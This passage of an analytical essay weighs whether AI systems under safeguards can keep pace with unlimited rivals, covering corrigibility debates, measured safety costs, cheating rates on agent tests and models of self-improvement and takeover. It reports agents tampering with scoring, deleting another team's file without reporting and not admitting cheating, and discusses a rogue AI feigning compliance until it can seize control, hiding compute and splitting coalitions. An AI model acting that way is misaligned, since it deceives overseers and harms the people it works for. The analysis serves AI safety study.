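Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, objected in the discussion of Christiano's essay that corrigibility conflicts with long-run success. People make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. An AI that defers to those mistakes will do worse than one that works out what people ultimately want and plans for it, especially if unaligned AIs are ready to exploit human errors. People also often fail to understand complex or subtle strategies, and they cannot copy a strategy they don't understand.

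Christiano replied that a deferential AI could act on requests as broad as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which leave the strategy to the AI. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower requests, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" to mean narrow requests when arguing that his approach was safe, and broad ones when arguing that it was competitive.

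Christiano explained that the narrow requests were part of one step in training. The AI people finally used would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement of which resources are worth having would reflect everything unaligned AIs know. It would follow the preferences people have "on reflection", or roughly what they would want after thinking it through. Another participant, Issa Rice, pointed out that reflection changes people's minds about many things, so an AI that followed their considered preferences would probably make them unhappy in the present.

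Christiano's reply keeps the AI competitive by having it defer to a prediction of what a person would approve after reflection, instead of the person's actual approval. The AI can then carry out a plan at once. A person who has to approve a plan can reject one that makes no sense to them, but under Christiano's proposal the person has to trust the prediction. Dai's objection therefore still applies to an AI that needs actual consent.

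Waiting for actual consent also takes up a larger share of an AI's time as the AI gets faster. An AI that works for 50 minutes and then waits 10 minutes for a person's approval spends a sixth of its time waiting. If the AI becomes ten times faster and the person does not, it does the same work in 5 minutes and spends two-thirds of its time waiting. Its developers could have it ask for approval less often or let another AI approve routine steps, but both changes reduce human control.

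Dai also suggested treating strategy-stealing as a goal instead of an assumption. People would then ask how hard it is to make the assumption true. If it is too hard, it might be better to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, either by gaining a large enough lead or by coordinating governments.

### Measured costs

Carlsmith separates two disadvantages that people often combine under the name "alignment tax". The first is the effort needed to make an AI pursue the values its makers chose. The second comes from the values themselves and would remain even if the technical problem were solved, because an AI that refuses to steal may still lose to one that steals. Published measurements are narrower than either, and mostly show how much one safeguard lowers performance on one test.

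The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, while the released model solved 81 per cent, so the cut doubled the failure rate. It also put the released model behind a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7 per cent. But Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent, so the cut removed fewer than 10 of the 57 percentage points that the new round of training would otherwise have added.

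Moonshot aimed the cut at a single skill, and the model stayed strong elsewhere. According to Kimi's own announcement, it scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. Without a score for the uncut version, we can't tell whether the cut harmed general coding, but the released model could still compete with leading American ones.

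Anthropic offers a cleaner comparison, because it releases the same model with two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic published Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for the previous pair, released in September. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports 60.9 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8 per cent for Fable 5.1, which is about 8 per cent lower. The test's 66 tasks cover subjects such as computational biology, formal proofs and the performance of graphics chips. None of them involves hacking, but the cybersecurity safeguards still passed some to an older, weaker model.

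Each score has a standard error of about two points. If the errors are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7 per cent of the time. But Anthropic attributes the gap to its safeguards, and says the test used an earlier, less precise version of them. The gap is also small compared with recent progress. Fable 5, released in June, had scored 42.0 per cent, so less than three months of development added nearly three times as many points as the safeguards took away.

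Most users hardly notice these safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. It is harder to tell whether the burden will grow, because more dangerous abilities increase it while more precise safeguards reduce it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because of greater hacking ability, which means blocking some harmless work. But improved classifiers, the programs that decide what to block, made fewer mistakes than those Fable 5 had at launch.

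A crude safeguard can make a system less safe. In one set of simulated attacks that paddo describes, the safeguards sent 64 per cent of requests to weaker models, and every successful attack came from a weaker model's answer. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Mythos 5.1 also refuses some dangerous requests that the weaker models accept, so it is far from unlimited. The difference between the two versions shows what the system loses to one layer of safeguards, and a system with no limits might gain more.

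*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) suggests how much a system can gain by breaking rules, at least on tests that leave shortcuts open. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test system's files. Cheating added at most about 15.4 points, since the models might have solved some of the same tasks honestly if they had obeyed the rules. Strict instructions that threatened automatic failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more when told not to.

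In a long contest, a limit matters most if it slows AI research. An AI that will not attack other people's computers may lose some opportunities but still improve itself at full speed. A safeguard that interrupts work on graphics chips, as Fable's did, slows work that makes later AIs faster, so the loss can compound. Moonshot's cut looks more like the first case. None of these tests followed a system through several rounds of self-improvement, so the size of a compounding loss is unknown.

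### Whether better models break more rules

In tests from December 2026, two of the most capable AI models cheated far less often than two weaker ones. This suggests that restraint does not greatly reduce ability, since if it did, we would expect the most capable models to break rules most often. The results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security company, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Of the two more capable models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Of the weaker two, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

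Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. One agent, assigned to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A customer would count that as a failure even though it freed up space. For customers, much of what developers call a limit is part of doing the job properly.

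The pattern does not prove that capability produces restraint, because all seven of the models that cheated least came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and those companies' training methods may explain it. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, though the true rate for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly found in its own tests that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape cheating, "and not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

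Earlier Claude models improved in the same direction. Anthropic trains its models to follow a set of written principles. In tests, Sonnet 4 violated them about 15 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 about 7.3 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 only 1.9 per cent. Developers have therefore made models more capable and more obedient at the same time.

Looser safeguards do not make up for weaker ability either. NIST, the American standards agency, described tests in which Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. On a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average.

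Low rates of cheating on ordinary tasks may not hold where cheating is more tempting. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the AI Security Institute's results for five leading models on hacking tasks, with 475 runs each. The models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. Even at a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that does a thousand tasks a day would commit about eight violations a day. Asking the agent would not reliably reveal them. In its own report, the institute found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules.

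These results weaken the premise that limits reduce capability or speed, but they don't refute it. A company can build one of the best models in the world without giving up restraint, and the differences between companies and between model generations are currently larger than any loss from safeguards that developers have measured. The same model would probably still do somewhat better with fewer safeguards, as the scores of Fable and Mythos suggest. Even a small difference could decide the outcome between otherwise equal rivals if it compounds.

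### What an unlimited system gives up

Safeguards can bring in enough income to make up for the performance they take away. Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone because of its safeguards, whereas only approved organisations get direct access to Mythos. The safeguards lower Fable's score by a few points on a test, but they let the company reach a far larger market, and the income can buy chips for the next model. An AI known to have no limits would have far fewer lawful customers, if any.

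This advantage belongs to the company, though, and not necessarily to the limited system. Anthropic owns both versions, so money from Fable can support work that uses Mythos. Anthropic can also sell the less limited model's results without giving customers control of it. For example, paddo reports that Mythos 5.1 powers a product that scans customers' code for security flaws, but customers cannot give it their own instructions. A developer could use income from a limited product to fund a much less limited AI that nobody outside the company ever uses.

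A rogue AI has a harder time earning money. It cannot enforce a contract without drawing attention to itself, and anyone it hires to act in its name can rob it or report it. Victims of theft have strong reasons to investigate. For example, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack that month. Theft also weakens the rules that would protect the AI's own property from stronger AIs. A single-goal AI would care about those rules only while it needed them, but that could be a long time.

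Large amounts of computing power are hard to hide. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, usually in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Suppliers, landlords and power companies know about these buildings. A rogue AI could instead spread itself over many stolen machines, but the slow connections between them would make it much harder to train a successor. A limited system whose owners pay for its computing doesn't have to hide its chips or make do with slow connections.

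Whether an unlimited AI produces more than a limited one depends on how likely it is to be discovered. Suppose limits reduce one system's monthly output by 8 per cent, while an unlimited rival works at full speed but has a 2 per cent chance each month that someone finds it and shuts it down. The unlimited AI's expected total output falls below the limited system's in the eighth month. If the monthly risk is only 0.1 per cent, this happens after about 14 years. An AI that expects to win within a few months has little reason to worry about either level of risk.

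An unlimited AI can also avoid most of these losses by behaving like a limited one. It can obey the law, earn money and accept correction for as long as this serves its goal, then stop once it no longer needs anyone's trust. Strategy-stealing is easier in this direction because the unlimited AI can take every action open to a limited system, which must refuse some of its rival's options. It can copy everything except a restraint that others can verify. Tests like Gray Swan's detect models that cheat often, but they would miss an AI that behaved perfectly until cheating could win it everything. To recognise that AI in advance, people would need to examine how it makes decisions as well as what it has done.

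## Whether a lead in self-improvement grows or shrinks

A limit that slows an AI by 10 per cent might hardly matter, or it might decide the whole contest. It depends on whether a small difference in speed fades or builds up over many rounds of self-improvement. Suppose an AI's capability, S, grows according to

dS/dt = c × S^p

Here c is a constant that is lower for an AI working under limits, and p measures how strongly an AI's intelligence speeds up its self-improvement. If p is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves itself twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. If p is 0.5, it improves only about 1.4 times as fast, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is 2, it improves four times as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

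In this example, an unlimited AI has c = 1, a limited AI has c = 0.9, and both start at S = 1. Time is measured in growth periods, each long enough for the unlimited AI to multiply its capability by about 2.7 if p were 1.

| p | Growth periods | Unlimited AI | Limited AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 36 | 30 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2,601 | 2,116 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 10 | about 22,000 | about 8,100 | 2.7 |
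| 1 | 46 | about 10^20 | about 10^18 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 100 | 9.2 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 101 |

With p = 0.5, the ratio never passes about 1.23. With p = 1, the ratio grows without bound, but it takes about 46 growth periods to reach 100, and both AIs would probably run into physical limits long before that. With p = 2, it goes from about 11 to about 100 in less than a hundredth of a growth period. The equation makes the unlimited AI infinitely capable at t = 1, which is impossible, so growth would have to slow before then, but the lead could already be enormous.

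The same 10 per cent handicap can therefore be trivial or fatal, depending on p. The model also omits copying, so the limited AI never learns from its rival.

The limited AI falls behind in time at the same rate whatever p is. After ten months it has the capability that the unlimited AI had after nine, so the gap in capability is what the unlimited AI gained in the tenth month, which depends on p. A head start can make up for this. If the limited AI starts a year earlier, it stays ahead for its first ten years. Steep returns help whichever AI starts early, whether or not it is limited. If p is 2, a head start of more than about 0.11 growth periods lets the limited AI reach the explosive stage first, and its rival may never catch up.

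The value of p can also change as AIs become more capable. Suppose it is 2 until an AI's capability reaches 10, then drops to 0.5 without any sudden change in the AI's speed. The ratio peaks at about 2.3 and then falls back towards 1.23. An AI with a temporarily larger lead would have to use it before it shrank.

### What is known about the returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed that each side in the debate write down its expected returns as a curve, so that historical evidence could rule some out. He looked for evidence in human evolution, computer chips and chess programs. For example, our ancestors' brains kept growing for a few million years, which would be odd if extra brain tissue had quickly stopped being useful. But those brains were not designing better ones, so their growth is evidence that intelligence helped survival, and only weak evidence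 about the value of p.

Whether chess programs show diminishing returns to computing power depends on how capability is measured. Returns appear to diminish in rating points, which rose at a fairly steady rate while computing power grew exponentially. But every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so capability measured by those odds grew exponentially too.

In a debate with Yudkowsky that began in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued that growth would be gradual and shared, because economies grow through many modest innovations that spread by trade and imitation. Farming and industry each sped up growth enormously without letting one village or firm outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that in those cases people improved their tools and institutions but couldn't redesign their own brains, which he considered the crucial step. Besides p, the two disagree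 about whether a single project could keep the returns to itself. Hanson can accept that returns are steep for the world as a whole and still deny that one project could capture them.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* accepts that self-improvement can give an AI a compounding advantage, but argues that this leads to a singleton only if self-improvement is also the fastest way to make progress. If an AI learns more from other people's discoveries than from its own, its rivals can learn from them too.

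METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which implies that the pace would have risen by about 20 per cent without it. METR was also confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change.

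Twice the pace suggests that p is above 1 if equal gains on the benchmarks represent equal percentage gains in capability, but nobody knows whether they do. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate from 2 to 1.4 times the earlier pace, and different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main steps.

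A new method can also speed up progress, even if no AI helped invent it. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when models trained to reason at length before answering first appeared.

### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic proposed a more direct measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from broad instructions and people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work but did none of it entirely on its own, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology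 site IT之家.

The company collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude judged how automated it was. The estimate depends on Claude's ability to rate its own contribution. Generous grading probably doesn't explain a rise as large as the one from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, though it may have inflated the exact figures.

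The tasks that people still do limit how much AI can speed up research, a relationship that engineers call Amdahl's law. If the tasks Claude led had taken up 26 per cent of all research time and now took none, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74 per cent would take as long as before. At Anthropic, according to The Decoder, human code review has already become the bottleneck. The gain would be much larger if AI took over the remaining steps as well, because the last human step holds up everything else.

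Researchers disagree about how much progress would speed up if research labour became faster. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that its staff would have to become about 40 times as productive to double overall progress, roughly ten times the boost it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this. Its author guesses that progress would double if everyone worked about 5 times as fast, and reads another group's model as implying about 8 times. If each doubling of labour speed multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor, one doubling would speed up progress by about 35 per cent on the 5-fold estimate, 26 per cent on the 8-fold estimate and 14 per cent on Anthropic's.

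Depending on which of these figures is used, p can be above or below 1. Suppose that each doubling of an AI's capability doubles the speed of its research labour, but also makes the next doubling take 20 per cent more work. On Redwood's guess, each doubling still takes less time than the last, and p is about 1.17. The unlimited AI in the earlier example would then be 100 times as capable as its limited rival after about 5.5 growth periods. On Anthropic's estimate, each doubling takes more time than the last, p is about 0.92, and the unlimited AI never becomes more than about 4 times as capable as its rival. The 20 per cent is only an illustration, but the example shows that well-informed people disagree by enough to reverse the conclusion.

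### Chips and experiments

AI research needs chips as well as labour. A researcher with a new idea has to test it, often by training a model, and thinking faster doesn't make the chips run faster. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as people but had only the same chips would soon spend most of its time waiting for results. It could use that time to choose better experiments or find ways to run them on fewer chips, and the value of p depends heavily on how much computation this can save.

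The supply of chips is growing quickly, but far more slowly than an AI with p = 2 would grow in its last stages. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To get more than its share of these chips, an AI would have to buy, steal or make them, all of which are slower than rewriting software.

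So far, researchers have not found that such shortages are stopping the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI research at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026) lists the absence of strong diminishing returns among the main conclusions of *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR's finding covers only one year, and much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Even an AI that is very good at designing chips may have to wait for a factory to be built. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not be enough to produce one.

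### Leads in time and leads in capability

A follower can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in capability. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used this fact to argue that one project could come to dominate even if AI progress were gradual and spread among many. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a single new ship could often defeat a whole fleet of old ones. If progress is 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should be as good as a 30-year lead was then, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months should be enough.

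Kokotajlo thought leads of that length were common among technology companies. In his model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the most hoarded discoveries is ahead and makes new ones slightly faster than the rest. It can widen its lead over its nearest rival even though the rest of the world combined makes far more discoveries. He gave this route at least a 30 per cent chance of producing a project that could take over the world.

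A few months later he found a mistake in his argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 90 discoveries that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival makes 30 a year. The project is three years ahead. If the rival's pace rises to 300 a year, the same 90 discoveries are a lead of less than four months.

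Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. Similarly, the leading project's lead in time stays constant if every project keeps its ideas to itself and relies only on its own work. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research drives most of the acceleration and helps both projects equally. The leader then pulls slightly further ahead in capability, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a period of rapid progress would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

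The correction matters less for a single-goal AI that does nearly all its own research and publishes none of it. Such an AI stays the same amount of time ahead of its rivals, and its lead in capability grows as long as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Whether the lead grows depends mainly on the share of progress that the leader makes and keeps to itself, and having a single goal does not guarantee that this share will be large.

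### How followers catch up

Some of what a leader learns reaches its rivals as soon as it succeeds. A rival that sees a new ability knows that it is possible, and can stop spending money on approaches that don't lead to it. Staff who change jobs take with them knowledge of what worked and, just as usefully, what failed. Leaks and spies can pass on the details. England passed laws to keep its early industrial machinery in the country, but entrepreneurs and spies smuggled out the plans. Even with such knowledge, rivals can take time to catch up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

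AI developers also have a faster method called *distillation*, in which they train their own model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. They don't need the stronger model's code or training data. But distillation works only on models that others can question, and it brings a follower close to the leader more easily than past it. To get ahead, the follower has to make its own discoveries.

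Adding copying to the growth model can keep the ratio from growing indefinitely. If p is 1 and the limited AI, besides improving itself, copies its rival at a rate of a tenth of the difference between them per growth period, the ratio levels off at 2. Without copying, it would have passed 100. If the rate is a half, the ratio levels off at 1.2. With p = 2, copying at a tenth only lowers the ratio at t = 0.999 from 101 to about 91, because the unlimited AI makes almost all its gains in the last moments, when there is too little time left to copy much of them.

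In practice, followers have stayed fairly close. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best publicly available *closed* models, which companies keep on their own computers. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

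Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that the best open model had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated that gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but only four to six on tests with public ones. This may be because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

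A single release can change the measured gap between open models and the leading ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap was widest, at 9.8 months, in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was narrowest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, its next major model. The two comparisons use different tests, but in either one, a trend drawn from a few releases is unreliable.

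Without any copying, a 10 per cent handicap would produce a three-month gap after 30 months. But the open-weight developers also have fewer chips, and they have not fallen steadily further behind, so copying has probably made up for a good deal of their disadvantage, though it has not closed the gap. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. If progress has doubled in pace, a three-month gap now contains as much improvement as a six-month gap did before.

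These measurements almost certainly understate the lead, because Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The measurements also come from an industry in which leading companies sell access to their models and hire one another's staff. A hidden AI would give its rivals no answers to learn from and would have no staff to lose, so a gap of a few months between companies doesn't show that a secretive AI would be only a few months ahead. But an AI can't easily earn money from customers while keeping its abilities secret.

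As costs fall, more followers can afford a given level of AI ability. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, note that at this rate the price of a $50,000 car would fall to $296 in two years. Both papers describe the cost of using a model, not training it.

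Cheaper AI helps defenders most when they need to reach a fixed level of capability rather than match the leader. If a model can find the flaws in a bank's software today, almost any bank will be able to afford an equally good one in two years. Whether that is good enough depends on what attackers have by then, and they benefit from the same savings. The leader benefits too. If a model costs a thirteenth as much to run, the leader can run thirteen times as many copies for the same money, so lower costs alone do not change its position relative to its rivals.

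Chips spread much less easily than ideas. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A follower with a perfect copy of the leader's best model but a seventh of its chips would score the same on a benchmark, but it could run only a seventh as many copies and experiments, so it would get far less done.

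### Telling a temporary lead from a lasting one

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a paper by RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma (2026), examines when a lead will last by modelling two economies that compete in advanced AI. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. A first mover's gain is temporary if diffusion and the difficulty of investing quickly narrow the gaps. The first mover has a *decisive economic advantage* if the gaps reinforce one another, so that they widen and the follower becomes less and less able to compete.

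A simplified version with only one gap shows why the size of a lead is a poor guide to whether it will grow or shrink. Suppose the leader is 10 per cent ahead, and each year its advantages widen the gap by 20 per cent while imitation narrows it by 30 per cent. The lead shrinks by a tenth every year, to about 3.5 per cent after ten years. If the leader's advantages widen the gap by 40 per cent a year instead, the same 10 per cent lead grows to about 26 per cent. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found both patterns. In some simulations, a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance.

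Rapid self-improvement can produce a lasting lead, but Sytsma found two other ways to get one. If customers use the leader's AI more widely, it gets more experience to learn from, so it improves and attracts more use. The leader can also spend its earnings on hardware that the follower can't afford. Both depend on customers, investors and lawful ownership, so they favour a limited system over a rogue one.

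Only the route through self-improvement clearly favours an AI that accepts no limits, and even there a rival with a long enough head start could win. A lead gained this way is also the hardest to stop. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower could often delay or avoid a lasting lead that came from use and reinvestment, especially if it acted while the gap was small, but intervention generally did little against a lead driven by rapid self-improvement once it was under way. The simulations assume that people can deploy advanced AI reliably and never lose control of it, so they apply to a rogue AI only by analogy. An AI that improves its own software might give its rivals much less warning than a country gets from seeing a competitor's factories and sales grow.

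## When being ahead is enough to end the contest

A growing lead ends the contest only when its holder can use it to overpower everyone else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a head start of six months might be enough. In his example, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to a "crossover", the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. It then needs only three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A leader that starts six months before its nearest rival becomes strongly superintelligent while the rival is still three months short of its own crossover, and can use that time to disable the rival.

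Bostrom thought gaps of this length were ordinary. He looked at six technologies that mattered to the superpowers, including atomic bombs, satellites and long-range missiles, and found that the leader was between about 1 and 60 months ahead of its nearest follower. He also expected an AI to guard its lead better than a company can, because it has no staff to poach or bribe. But his example depends on a very fast final stage. If that stage took three years instead of three months, the rival would reach its own crossover two and a half years before the leader finished.

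### Why an AI might use an advantage that a state would not

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect that an AI able to take over the world would be less likely than a state to hold back. Few states would risk all their territory for a 10 per cent chance of expanding it tenfold. An AI that values resources linearly would consider that gamble just as good as keeping what it has, and would accept it if the chance rose to 11 per cent. Human leaders are also unsure what seizing power would lead to, since revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. A superintelligence might foresee the result more clearly.

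Human conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can exclude the other 25, and 20 of those 35 can exclude the other 15. Anyone who foresees this has reason to defend the existing rules. An AI that acts as a single agent doesn't have this problem. Bostrom's point about gambling applies to fewer AIs, because an AI whose goal is to keep one factory running has as little reason to gamble as any state.

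His historical comparison is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which the United States could in theory have used to create a singleton. It could have threatened a first strike on any country that started a nuclear programme, and carried it out if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening such a strike. A milder option was to give up the monopoly in exchange for a strong international authority. The United States tried this in 1946 with the Baruch plan, which would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under a United Nations agency and removed the great powers' veto in nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

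The American nuclear monopoly, usually cited as an example of restraint, may never have been decisive. In the discussion under Grace's post on Bostrom's chapter, one participant noted that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and had still recovered. Losing a few cities to the few bombs that existed would probably not have crippled it. If so, sole possession of nuclear weapons was not a large enough lead, and the case is weak evidence of how a leader would behave if it could win with little loss. Bostrom similarly noted that a first strike would be far more tempting to a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without killing anyone.

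### Stronger than each rival, or stronger than all of them

"There's a big gap between 'more powerful than anybody' and 'more powerful than everybody'", Millidge said in his December 2025 talk, and he expected coalition politics to take place in that gap. An old model of battle gives an idea of how wide it can be. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described two forces, A and B, that shoot at each other. Each side loses fighters at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are:

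dA/dt = −b × B and dB/dt = −a × A

Here *a* and *b* are the quality of each side's fighters. It follows that a × A² − b × B² stays the same throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product of quality and the square of its numbers wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Suppose a leader faces three rivals, each with as many fighters as the leader has. If the rivals unite, their strength is 3², or 9, so the leader's fighters must be more than nine times as good as theirs to win. If the leader fights the rivals one at a time, it loses part of its force in each battle. If its fighters are *q* times as good as theirs, the square of the fraction remaining is 1 − 1/*q* after the first battle and 1 − 3/*q* after the third, so it wins all three if *q* is greater than 3. With *q* = 4, the leader would beat the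 three in turn and finish with half its force, but it would lose to all three together, and the coalition would keep about three-quarters of its fighters.

The advantage of fighting rivals one at a time grows with their number. To beat ten rivals, the leader's quality must exceed 100 if they unite, but only 10 if it fights them one at a time. Adding fighters is easier for the leader than having to make them better. If its fighters are no better than its rivals', it needs just over three times as many as each rival has to beat three united rivals. An AI that can copy itself may need only more chips to add fighters.

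A leader can also prevent the coalition from forming. In the same discussion under Grace's post, participants argued over how Cortés and Pizarro, each with a few hundred Spaniards, had conquered empires of millions. Disease helped them, as did the many local rebels who joined them expecting to be better off afterwards. Some participants concluded that the Spaniards' own advantage was not decisive. Kokotajlo argued instead that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side on strategy in a war between human factions, and be in charge when the war ended. Rivals that distrust one another more than they fear the leader may never unite against it, even if they would win by doing so.

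Lanchester's square law applies only if every fighter can aim at any enemy. In a narrow pass, where only a few can fight at once, strength is quality times numbers, rather than quality times the square of numbers. The leader then needs a quality of 3 whether or not its rivals unite. Neither formula fits real battles consistently, because terrain, surprise and morale also matter.

Conflicts between AIs may fit neither. In an attack on software, a thousand defenders who run the same program share the same flaw, so one attacker who finds it can break into all their machines. The defenders still gain from uniting, because the first to discover the flaw can send everyone the repair. Persuasion moves supporters between sides rather than wearing forces down, so with each success one side gains a supporter and the other loses one. Ten AIs making the same case may be no more convincing than one. In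 economic competition both sides can grow, and a coalition's main way to apply pressure is to refuse to trade. The lesson that carries over from Lanchester is that the lead a winner needs depends on whether its opponents' strengths add up, multiply or duplicate one another.

### Routes from lead to control

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes weapons that a country can reveal and still use from those that work only while they are secret. A country may win without a fight by threatening to use a weapon it has revealed, but it has to cause damage with a secret weapon to gain anything from it. A rogue AI would depend mostly on secret weapons because it cannot safely reveal itself.

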